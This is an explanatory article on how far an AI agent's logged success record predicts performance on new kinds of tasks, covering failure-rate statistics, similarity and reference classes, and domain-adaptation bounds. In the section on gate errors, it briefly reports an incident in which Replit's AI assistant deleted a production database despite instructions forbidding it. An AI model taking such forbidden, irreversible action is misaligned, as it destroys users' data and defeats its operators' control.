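# Judging whether a new task falls within an AI agent's reliability record

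## What does an agent's reliability record cover?

An AI agent is a language model together with its scaffold, which consists of the tools the model can call, the prompts that instruct it, and the control loop that returns the result of each action to it. Organisations use agents to change code, query databases, answer customers and make purchases. Anyone who runs an agent for a while builds up a log of what it attempted and how each attempt turned out, which is the obvious basis for deciding how much to leave to the agent. Eventually the agent is asked to do a kind of work that isn't in the log, and someone has to decide, either case by case or by a rule, how much of the old evidence still applies.

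A *task* is a request together with the environment in which the agent must carry it out, so "update this library" is a different task in two different codebases. A *reliability record* is the set of logged tasks an agent has attempted, each with its outcome, which is treated here as either success or failure. The *record distribution* is the distribution of tasks that the record samples, meaning the kinds of work that arrived while someone kept the log and their proportions. A *permission gate* is a rule for whether an agent may act alone on a task, must ask a person first, or may not act at all. It may be software or a paragraph in a team's policy. Because the rule is applied before the agent acts, it relies on a prediction of how the agent will perform. This prediction is hard because the agent can fail more often on a new task even when its wording and the tools it requires resemble those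 of earlier tasks.

### A record of 600 runs

In an invented example, a software team has supervised a coding agent through 600 runs and counted 6 failures. Most of the runs were dependency updates, which move a project to a newer version of a library it uses. The rest were test repairs, which fix automated checks that have stopped working, and configuration changes, which alter the settings the software runs with.

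| Kind of task | Runs | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency updates | 450 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.6% |
| Test repairs | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.2% to 5.9% |
| Configuration changes | 30 | 2 | 6.7% | 0.8% to 22% |
| All runs | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.2% |

The team now wants the agent to run a database migration, which changes the structure of a live database and moves the existing data into the new structure.

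The record supports a fairly firm estimate for more work with the same mix of tasks. The observed failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 2.2%. (The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.) If the team assigns another 600 tasks in the same mix, it should expect about 6 failures, though 2 or 12 would not be very surprising. The estimate for configuration changes alone is much less precise, because 2 failures in 30 tasks are consistent with true rates from below 1% to above 20%.

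An agent with no recorded failures may still have a true failure rate above 0%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). If all 600 runs had succeeded, the limit would be 0.5%, or one failure in 200 tasks.

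The rule is familiar in drug safety, where a trial may end without any cases of the side effect that worries the investigators. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in that field, extends it to subgroups such as patients of one sex or age group. If we apply the rule to subgroups of the coding agent's tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate for configuration changes would be about 10% even if all 30 had succeeded. The record contains no database migrations, so it is compatible with any failure rate for them.

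The number of recorded failures also depends on how hard someone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about trials that report no harm. If an agent's dependency update passes its tests but breaks a rarely used feature a month later, the log still records it as a success.

By the rule of three, very high reliability takes many runs to demonstrate. In *New Paper*, an essay on their measurements of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering. They present this threshold as a judgement. A team that accepted it would need about 3,000 failure-free runs to support the lower figure at 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to support the higher one.

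### When new tasks are not drawn as the old ones were

All of this arithmetic assumes that new tasks come from the record distribution, and that the agent and its surroundings stay the same. Engineers in older fields can often defend such an assumption because they define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, and they specify in advance the demands it will meet, its "operational profile". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have no such profile, because they may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. A team can narrow the range by restricting what it asks for, as the invented team did for 600 runs until the migration request.

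The assumption can fail through *covariate shift*, in which the mix of tasks changes while the chance of failure on each given task stays the same. Suppose the team finishes its library upgrades and the queue fills with configuration changes. The agent handles these as well as it did before, but its average failure rate rises because it has always failed most often on this kind of task. Reweighting the 600 runs to match the new mix can correct for this if the record holds enough runs of each kind. Reweighting can't account for migrations, because even if the agent's chance of failing at one has stayed constant, nobody has observed it.

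In *concept shift*, the chance of failure changes even though the described task stays the same, for instance because the environment or the agent has changed. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with a customer-service agent that queries a flight database. On Monday the database returns departure, arrival, price and carrier, in that order. After an update on Tuesday, the same query returns the carrier first and the dates in a new format. An agent that relied on the order of the fields now misreads the answer. Comparing the customer's request with earlier ones would not reveal the problem, because the request is the same.

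When Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and altered formats in this way, most agents kept nearly all of their original success rate. But their tests did not include database schema changes or new interface versions, which are closer to what a deployed agent encounters over a year.

### Two kinds of error, and a way to score predictions

A gate can make two kinds of error. It can let through a task that the agent then fails (a *false permit*), or send a person a task that the agent would have completed successfully (a *false referral*). The two errors seldom do equal harm. A false referral of a dependency update takes an engineer a few minutes, but a false permit can do much more damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of the coding platform Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. How strict a gate should be depends on the harm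 each error would do.

Setting a cutoff requires a score, and how well a score ranks tasks is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

Suppose a predictor scores four tasks at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent succeeds on the tasks scored 0.9 and 0.6 and fails on the other two. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs. The success at 0.9 outranks both failures. The success at 0.6 outranks the failure at 0.3 but not the failure at 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A gate that permitted every task scored above 0.65 and referred the rest would produce one false permit (the task at 0.7) and one false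 referral (the task at 0.6).

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75, even though they would be very different as probabilities. *Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates, is a separate property, and a calibrated predictor can still be useless to a gate. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the gate choose which tasks to refer.

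### The same average, different failures

Rabanser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what an average success rate leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service; the team used 26 of its airline tasks, in which the agent must leave a booking database in the correct final state. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero where the provider allowed it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, injected tool failures or changed data formats.

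One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, is closely relevant to interpreting a record. For each task, let *p̂* be the share of the five runs that succeeded. The task's score is (2*p̂* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. Among agents that succeed in 60% of runs, one that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

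Real agents fall between these poles. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent whose every result was a coin flip would average 0.20 over five runs. Three agents have nearly equal success rates, between 49.9% and 52.8%, but their consistencies are 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73, so their patterns of failure are quite different. An agent can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, succeeded in only 20.5% of runs on τ-bench but had a consistency of 0.76, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time. The range of 30% to 75% in the earlier essay is out of date because the preprint's formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, and the team has since corrected it.

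The agents' own confidence did little to identify the failures. After each run, the researchers asked the agent how sure it was of its result, from 0 to 100. The AUROC of these answers ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 on the dashboard, and the most accurate of the 15 agents, with a success rate of 80.0%, scores 0.54. Calibration had improved in recent models, but on GAIA their ability to rank successes above failures had not, and in some of the newest it had worsened. These figures may overstate how useful confidence would be to a permission gate, because the agents had seen the whole run when they answered, and a gate must decide beforehand.

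Success also varied with details that a summary of the record would normally omit. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions as hurried users might write them, with typos and abbreviations but the same content, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original success rate. The same agent could also have quite different reliability scores on GAIA and τ-bench, so a record from one kind of work may not apply to another.

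The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and one of them supplied only 26 tasks. The team excluded the other 24 of that benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. In GAIA, the team found agents going straight to websites that host the answers. A company's own log is unlikely to have fewer such problems than a benchmark that specialists have audited.

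The invented team ran each of its 600 tasks only once, so its record cannot distinguish the patterns that the five-run design reveals. The 2 failures among 30 configuration changes might come from one type of change that the agent always gets wrong, such as changes to access rights, or equally from a 1-in-15 chance of failure on any configuration change. If the agent always fails on access rights, a gate that recognises those changes can refer them and permit the rest. If the failures are random, comparing tasks will not predict them, and the team has to check every result or accept the losses. Rerunning the two failed changes five times each, in a copy of the original environment, would do much to show which explanation is right.

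## In which respects must two tasks be alike?

The invented team might argue that the agent can handle the database migration because it is similar to the configuration changes in the record. Both consist largely of edits to short text files that control how other software behaves. But the team could undo any of the 600 earlier changes by restoring the old files, and restoring files does not bring back customer data that a migration has deleted. Whether the migration counts as similar depends on which respect matters, the kind of files edited or whether the work can be undone.

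The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that every claim of similarity has this gap. His essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" was published in 1970 and again in a 1972 collection, and is available in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). In its core argument, Goodman considers a series of attempts to define similarity without naming a respect.

Counting shared properties cannot show which tasks are more alike. If one shared property is enough for similarity, everything is similar to everything else, because any two things share some property; if all properties must be shared, nothing is similar to anything else, because no two things share them all. Nor can the count measure degrees of similarity. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it, and he shows that every pair then shares the same number of properties. Consider a world of three tasks: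 a migration, a configuration change and a dependency update. The migration and the configuration change belong together to two classes, the pair itself and the class of all three. The migration and the dependency update also belong together to two. In a world of *n* things, any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out of a class that contains both.

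Most of these classes are arbitrary, so one could argue that only important properties should count, but Goodman answers that importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

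Goodman concludes that "similar" is incomplete until someone names the respect, much as "moving" is incomplete without a frame of reference. Naming the respect also makes the word redundant, since "similar in being reversible" only means that both things are reversible. He adds that the future will certainly resemble the past in some respect, but this doesn't help predict it, because wherever the next data point falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points. Similarity to earlier tasks is therefore not a reason to expect success until the team says which shared property is supposed to keep the failure rate low, and why.

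*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) accepts much of this critique but argues that it does not justify abandoning similarity. It draws on the psychologist Amos Tversky's model, in which similarity rises with the weight of the features two things share and falls with the weight of the features only one of them has. Once the weights are fixed, the model gives definite answers. Unlike Goodman's bystander, a permission gate has a fixed purpose, so a respect matters to the extent that the agent's chance of success depends on it. Which respects those are is an empirical question that the wording of the tasks doesn't settle.

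### One task, several reference classes

Philosophers of probability know a version of this difficulty as the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, gives it a general treatment. The argument has four steps:

1. To estimate the chance of a single event from a record, one places the event in a class and uses the frequency observed in that class.
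2. Every event belongs to many classes.
3. The frequencies in these classes usually differ.
4. The frequencies do not show which class is the right one.

The record therefore gives several estimates for the same event and no reason to prefer any of them. The migration is a coding task for this team, a class with 6 failures in 600 runs, or 1.0%. It also edits short settings files, and if the configuration changes make up that class, the failure rate is 2 in 30, or 6.7%. It is also an irreversible change to live data, and the record contains no runs of that kind.

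Hans Reichenbach gave a traditional answer: use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works badly here because thirty runs are hardly reliable statistics, and because the rule leaves out reversibility, which may be the respect that matters most, just because the record has no data on it.

Hájek argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that offers real guidance, including the view of probability as frequency. He separates a metaphysical question (what is *the* probability of this event?) from an epistemological one (which probability should guide us?). In his view, the metaphysical question disappears once we accept that probabilities are always conditional. On that view, there is one chance of failure given a configuration change and another given an irreversible change, but no chance of failure as such. He concedes that the epistemological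 question remains, and a permission gate's decisions depend on the answer to it.

An organisation that makes many predictions at once is in a somewhat better position. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Requiring predictions to be right in every possible subdivision of the data would be too strict, because nobody could verify that with finite data.

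### Four candidates for the relevant respect

**Wording and topic** are the easiest respects to observe, since requests usually arrive as text, and they are mostly what text embeddings measure. But "rename the email column" reads the same whether the database is a disposable test copy or the one customers are using. Surface resemblance can also mislead specialists. In *Measuring the Relative Similarity and Difficulty Between AI Benchmark Problems*, Pereyda and Holder (2020) trained a neural network on equal mixtures of two image datasets and compared its accuracy on the mixture with its accuracy on each dataset alone. They expected MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to be closest to Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. But on their similarity scale, where a dataset scores 1 against itself, MNIST scored 0.22 against Fashion-MNIST and 0.29 against CIFAR-10, a set of photographs.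 The difference is small, and they could only guess at its cause.

**Required skills** are closer to the reason an agent succeeds. A database migration, for example, requires writing commands, ordering the steps safely and planning how to undo them. But nobody has a list of an agent's skills. A list based on how an engineer would do the work may not match how the agent does it, and an agent that has each skill may still fail to combine them.

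**Environment and tools** cause failures that have little to do with the request. The migration is in a codebase the agent knows, with the same tests and access rules, but it requires a connection to a live database that the agent has never used. In Rabanser and colleagues' flight-database example, an old request failed after only the environment changed.

**Shared causes of failure** bear most directly on the team's question. Suppose the two configuration changes failed because the agent confused the test settings with the live ones. The same confusion could ruin a migration, so those failures are relevant even though the requests have few words in common. If the agent had instead got an unusual syntax rule wrong in one settings file, the failures would be weak evidence about the migration. The team can't distinguish these cases using a log that records only success or failure. Even a log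 with good diagnoses won't cover causes that no earlier task could trigger, such as a migration that locks a table while customers are trying to use it.

The closer a respect comes to what the team wants to know, the harder it is to observe before the agent acts.

### Similarity defined by performance

Similarity can also be defined by outcomes, without naming the respects in which tasks must be alike. Mahajan, Tzannetos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents*, call two tasks similar if seeing an agent's performance on one reduces uncertainty about its performance on the other. They assume that tasks share underlying skills, but since those skills are unknown, they look for evidence of them in the results of many agents. The agents in their study are small neural networks that act in simulated environments, not language models.

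The formal criterion is *mutual information*. Pick an agent at random from a population. Let *X* be 1 if it succeeds at task A and 0 if it fails, and let *Y* be the same for task B. The uncertainty about *X* is its entropy, H(*X*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the probabilities of success and failure. Entropy is 1 bit if half the agents succeed and 0 if all of them do. The similarity of the tasks is

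I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*),

the uncertainty about *X* minus the uncertainty that remains on average once *Y* is known.

Suppose 100 different agents each attempt one configuration change and one migration, with these results:

| | Migration succeeds | Migration fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration change succeeds | 40 | 10 |
| Configuration change fails | 10 | 40 |

Half of the agents succeed at the migration, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Of the 50 that succeeded at the configuration change, 80% also succeed at the migration, which leaves an entropy of 0.72 bits. Of the 50 that failed at the configuration change, 20% succeed at the migration, which also leaves 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.28 bits. If all four cells held 25 agents, the mutual information would be zero, and the result of the configuration change would not help predict the result of the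 migration.

Two properties of mutual information matter for a permission gate. First, it ignores the direction of a relationship, so swapping the 40s and 10s would leave it at 0.28 bits, even though success at the configuration change would then predict failure at the other task. Second, it is small whenever outcomes rarely vary. If 99% of agents succeed at a task, the initial uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, and the task's mutual information with any other task cannot exceed that. A task that every agent completes has a similarity of zero to every other task, even though success on it is easy to predict.

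The definition is also symmetric, whereas a measure based on outcomes can be asymmetric. In *A partition-based similarity for classification distributions*, Helm, Mehta and colleagues (2020) measure how well the best categories for one classification task would serve another after relabelling. For example, a classifier that identifies cat and dog breeds can also separate cats from dogs, but a classifier trained only for the second task can't identify breeds. Their measure needs a model trained on each task.

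To estimate mutual information, Mahajan and colleagues draw an agent from a population of snapshots saved at different stages of training, run it once on each of the two tasks, record both results, and repeat. They enter the counts in a table like the one above. To make the agents differ, they blocked certain actions in some and trained others on an uneven mix of tasks. They then trained another network to turn each task into a vector, so that pairs of tasks with higher mutual information have a larger inner product and harder tasks have longer vectors.

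They tested the vectors by using an agent's results on a short quiz to predict whether it would succeed on a new task. In one environment, the agent moves along a line and must collect the right keys to open a door. In the other, it balances a pole on a cart, and the effect of its pushes varies from task to task. Each test example consisted of a random agent, its results on a random quiz of 1 to 20 tasks, and one new task. The method predicted success if a weighted average of the quiz results exceeded one half, with more weight on quiz tasks closer to the new one. Its accuracy was competitive with that of an idealised predictor that uses each agent's actual chance of success on the task. This was also true for new agents trained by different methods.

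In a separate test, the vectors were better at picking the most similar of ten tasks than either the distance between starting situations or the number of edits needed to turn one task's expert solution into another's. This comparison favours the method, because the researchers used mutual information to decide which answer was correct.

Applying the definition to a new kind of task requires results from agents that have attempted it. The trained network can place an unseen task without any agent attempting it, but Mahajan and colleagues showed this only for new tasks from an environment on which they had trained it. To apply the definition, the invented team would need other agents' results on comparable migrations. If the team has a safe copy of its database where it could collect such results, it would learn more by running its own agent there.

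The definition also assumes that the new agent resembles the population. When Mahajan and colleagues used a population in which no agent could pick up keys, the tasks fell into two groups, those that need no key and those that need at least one, because every agent failed the second group regardless of which keys a task required. A population of weak coding agents could likewise make all migrations look alike and hide differences that matter for a stronger agent.

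### Does the same subject mean the same reliability?

People often extend trust by subject, so an assistant that has done well on medical questions gets more of them. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tests this habit on 316 tasks. The researchers took 31 public datasets in table form, on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to predict one column from the others without any labelled examples. Each dataset came with a standard column to predict, and the researchers added 285 tasks by using other columns as targets. The score was again the AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks rows where the answer is yes above rows where it is no.

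In many datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.9 on some tasks and below 0.5 on others. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in its scores and 12.8% of the variance in Llama's. For all four models, the average score on a dataset's other columns was a poor predictor of the score on its standard column.

Part of this variation arises because some columns are hard for any method to predict from the others. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data. The share of variance between datasets then rose to 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama. So even relative to what is achievable, the models do better on some subjects than on others. A gate, however, has to predict whether the agent will succeed, and the agent will still fail at tasks that no method can do.

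A shared question may matter more than a shared topic, although the seven datasets that fit this idea are too few to establish a rule. On three datasets for predicting whether a taxi ride will be long, GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.87 and 0.89, with only the city changing between Bogotá, Mexico City and Quito. On four datasets about diabetes, it scored between 0.50 and 0.79. Three of these were for identifying who has diabetes, and the lowest score was on the fourth, for predicting whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

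One agent's results also provide some evidence about how another will perform. Across the 31 standard tasks, the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Llama were correlated with an R² of 0.50, so one model's scores account for about half of the variance in the other's. Each model's scores correlated less closely with those of the conventional model, which suggests that the two language models share strengths and weaknesses that task difficulty alone doesn't explain.

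Asking the models about their own skill worked less well. Ren and colleagues gave each model a description of the task and asked it to predict its score, or to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1. The smaller models' answers did not correlate with their actual performance. GPT-4o's answers correlated somewhat, but for every model, the spread of its predictions across the rows was a better signal. This spread had an R² of 0.61 with performance for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Llama. A model that gives nearly the same probability for every row has probably found little information in the rows that helps it predict.

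These tasks are much simpler than an agent's work, since they involve one answer per row and no tools. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the public datasets may have been in their training data. The spread of predictions can also be seen only after the model has run on inputs from the new task. Running it first is harmless when the output is just a probability, but a trial migration has to run on a copy of the database.

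## What do domain-adaptation bounds guarantee?

Once the invented team has settled on a respect in which tasks should be alike, it still needs to know how much more often the agent may fail when new tasks only partly resemble the old ones. Researchers in *domain adaptation*, a branch of machine-learning theory, have proved inequalities that limit this increase. They study a classifier that has learned from labelled examples in a *source domain* and must then work in a *target domain*, where the inputs are available but the correct answers are not. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) gives the example of predicting heart disease from age and cholesterol. A classifier that learned from patients at a hospital in Budapest fits patients at a hospital in Long Beach, California, poorly because the two groups differ in age. For the team, the source domain is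 the record distribution and the target domain is the distribution of new tasks.

### The most that a change of mix can do

The simplest bound applies to a fixed agent under covariate shift. Let *r*(*x*) be the agent's chance of failing task *x*, let *P*(*x*) be the task's share of the record distribution, and let *Q*(*x*) be its share of the new tasks. Because *r* is the same in both cases, the average failure rates differ by

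R(*Q*) − R(*P*) = Σ (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) *r*(*x*).

Each chance of failure lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when the agent fails every task whose share has grown and succeeds at all the others. The sum then equals the total share those tasks have gained, which is the *total variation distance* between *P* and *Q*. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no task in common. The failure rate cannot rise by more than this distance and, by the same argument, cannot fall by more. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general version for classifiers, with an extra term for cases where the correct answers also differ between the domains.

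Suppose dependency updates fall from 75% to 25% of the team's queue and configuration changes rise from 5% to 55%, while test repairs stay at 20% and the tasks within each kind stay the same. The 50-point shift gives a total variation distance of 0.5, so the bound allows the failure rate to rise from 1% to 51%. If the failure rates observed for each kind hold, the actual rate will be about 4%. The bound is much higher because it ignores those observed rates and allows for an agent that fails every configuration change.

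The bound is more useful when most of the queue stays the same. If 2% of the next queue consists of migrations and the rest keeps its old mix, the distance is 0.02, and the average failure rate cannot exceed 3% even if the agent fails every migration. But this limit applies only to the average over the whole queue. For the migrations alone, the distance is 1, so the agent could fail all of them without violating the bound.

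The example also relies on a short list of kinds of task. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* that nobody can estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions from a finite sample. For example, two batches of 600 requests in ordinary language will probably have no request in common word for word, even if both come from the same distribution, so the batches alone can't show whether the distance is 0 or 1.

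### When nearby tasks have similar chances of failure

A tighter bound is possible if tasks that are close together have similar chances of failure. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be some distance between tasks, and suppose that the chance of failure changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance:

|*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *y*).

We can pair old tasks with new ones so that the pairs account for all of both distributions. Within each pair, the chances of failure differ by at most *L* times the distance between the two tasks, so the average difference is at most *L* times the average distance. The smallest average distance that any such pairing can achieve is the *Wasserstein distance* between the distributions. The overall failure rate can therefore change by at most *L* times the Wasserstein distance.

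For example, if *L* is 0.5 and the best pairing has an average distance of 0.2, the failure rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The total variation bound is the special case in which every two different tasks are at distance 1. The Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation distance, and *L* = 1 always works because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The bound's usefulness depends on *L*. Suppose a text-based distance puts renaming a column in a test database only 0.01 away from renaming it in the live one, and the agent fails 1% of the time on the test database and 91% of the time on the live one. Then *L* must be at least 90, and an average distance of 0.02 makes the bound exceed 100%. A distance that leaves out whatever makes the agent fail does not have a useful *L*, so choosing a distance raises Goodman's problem of choosing the respect in which tasks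 count as similar.

Anyone who predicts an outcome from nearby tasks relies on this smoothness assumption, whether they use a formula or just say that a request is close to something the agent has done before. Whether agents' failures are smooth over a given distance is a matter for experiments. The assumption also has to be combined with a dense record. Redko and colleagues report a guarantee for the rule that copies the outcome of the nearest recorded task. It assumes covariate shift, outcomes that are smooth with constant *L*, and a record in which every region of tasks appears at least *C* times as often as it does among the new tasks. To be wrong on at most a share ε of new tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

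(4*L*√*k* / (*C*εδ))^(*k*+1)

recorded tasks, where *k* is the number of features that describe a task. With only two features, *L* = 1, *C* = ½ and both ε and δ at 10%, this comes to about 1.4 billion. The formula covers the worst case, and a much smaller record may do well in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a record of 600. For migrations, *C* is zero and there is no guarantee at any size.

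### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) replace the total variation distance with a measure that counts only the differences between domains that a limited set of classifiers can detect. Their theorem covers classifiers that answer yes or no, so it does not apply directly to an agent, but the team can apply it to a rule that predicts from a task description whether the agent will succeed. The simplest rule always predicts success. It is wrong exactly when the agent fails, so its source-domain error is the agent's failure rate on the record, and its target-domain error is the failure rate the team wants to know.

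Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, the theorem is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ *d*(HΔH) + λ.

*H*, the *hypothesis class*, is the set of rules under consideration, for example all rules that draw a straight boundary through a space of task features. Two rules in *H* may disagree more often on tasks from one domain than on tasks from the other. The *HΔH-divergence*, *d*(HΔH), is twice the largest difference between the source and target disagreement rates for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in *H* achieves.

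The proof takes three steps, shown here for the rule that always predicts success. Let *h** be the best single rule for both domains.

1. Whenever the agent fails a new task, *h** either predicted the failure or was wrong. The target failure rate is therefore at most the share of new tasks on which *h** predicts failure, plus the target error of *h**.
2. When *h** predicts failure, it disagrees with the rule that always predicts success. The share of tasks on which this happens can differ between the domains by at most half the divergence.
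3. On the record, *h** predicts failure only where the agent did fail or where *h** is wrong. This share is at most the source failure rate plus the source error of *h**.

Adding these up gives the source failure rate, half the divergence, and the two errors of *h**, which together make λ.

### Measuring the divergence with a domain classifier

The divergence can be estimated without any outcomes from the new tasks. If two rules disagree on a region that contains many new tasks and few old ones, that region also serves to tell the domains apart, since one can call every task inside it new and every task outside it old. The more accurately a classifier can do this, the larger the divergence. For equal numbers of old and new tasks, a domain classifier that errs on a share *e* of them gives the distance

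2(1 − 2*e*).

This is commonly called the *proxy distance*. Acuna and colleagues trace it to an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. If the classifier can only guess, *e* is 50% and the distance is 0. If it errs 10% of the time, the distance is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Half of that is 0.8, so for an agent that fails on 1% of source tasks, the bound is 81% plus λ.

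| Error of the domain classifier | Proxy distance | Bound on the new failure rate if λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 48% | 0.08 | 5% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 21% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 51% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 81% |

The bound can guarantee a failure rate of 5% or less only if the domain classifier does barely better than a coin toss, which is unlikely for database migrations and dependency updates. But a large distance is not evidence that the agent will fail, because the classifier may rely on features that don't affect the agent's success. For example, if all migration requests carry the same ticket prefix, a classifier can separate them perfectly by that prefix. The bound then exceeds 100%, which gives the team no information about the failure rate.

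The proxy is also only an approximation. The exact calculation requires the best possible classifier built from pairs of rules in *H*. A practitioner instead trains one convenient classifier, and if that isn't the best one, the proxy understates the divergence. The divergence also depends on the choice of class. Redko and colleagues show an example in which old and new points are mixed together, and a linear classifier can't separate them but a nonlinear one does so fairly well. The same data therefore have quite different divergences under the two classes.

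The allowance for sampling error is a further difficulty for a small record. With *m* unlabelled tasks from each domain and probability 1 − δ, it is

4 √((2*V* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*).

*V* is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules on *k* features, it is *k* + 1. With 600 tasks from each domain, two features and 95% probability, the allowance is 1.11, which exceeds the highest possible failure rate of 1. With a text embedding of 768 numbers, the allowance is about 17. The invented team could still use the proxy to compare batches of tasks, but without a formal guarantee.

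### What λ hides

The other obstacle is that λ includes the best rule's error on the new tasks, which nobody can calculate without outcomes from those tasks. Redko and colleagues say that most bounds of this kind contain such a term, which they call "nonestimable", along with the source error and the divergence.

The flight database from Rabanser and colleagues shows that λ can make up nearly all of the bound. Suppose the agent fails 1% of requests on Monday and 60% after Tuesday's update, and no one can tell from a request's wording whether it will fail. The requests come from the same distribution on both days, so a domain classifier can only guess and the divergence is 0. The best single rule for the two days always predicts success. It errs 1% of the time on Monday and 60% on Tuesday, so λ is 61%. The bound is 1% + 0 + 61% = 62%, which is correct and close to the true rate of 60%. But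 to calculate λ, the team would have to measure the same failure rate that the bound was supposed to predict.

Divergence can be low because information has been thrown away. Many domain-adaptation methods train a neural network to represent both domains so that a classifier can't tell them apart. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes et al., 2019) gives a counterexample in which the domains become indistinguishable and the source error is small, but the task classifier fails in the target domain. Similarly, an embedding that gives migrations and configuration changes nearly identical vectors would make the proxy distance small, but might drop the information that one of them can't be undone.

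Applying the bound to agents raises two more problems. First, a single migration is not a distribution, and a domain classifier needs many examples from each side. If the team treats the one task as the whole target domain, any class of rules that can single it out will produce a divergence close to 2. Second, the team has to choose *H*. If the agent takes the place of the classifier, *H* should be the set of agents from which it was chosen, but it is unclear whether that means every setting of the model's weights, every prompt for this model, or something else. Using rules about the agent avoids this question, but the team still has to choose which rules to include. A larger class tends to raise the divergence and the sampling allowance, while a smaller one tends to raise λ.

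The *discrepancy distance*, which Mansour and colleagues introduced in 2009, extends the approach beyond yes-or-no predictions. It is also based on the two rules in *H* whose disagreement differs most between the domains, but it measures disagreement with a loss function, so it can compare rules that predict a 5% and a 40% chance of failure. When the loss counts errors, the distance equals half the HΔH-divergence. According to Redko and colleagues, the resulting bound is tighter in some plausible cases, such as when the same rule is best in both domains. But the bound has its own term that depends on target outcomes, and the theorem requires a symmetric loss, so a team can't use it to treat a false permit as a hundred times worse than a false referral.

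### Two impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift can't replace either a small λ or a small divergence. The result covers any method that receives labelled examples from the source domain and unlabelled ones from the target domain. For the team, these are the outcomes of old tasks and the descriptions of new ones.

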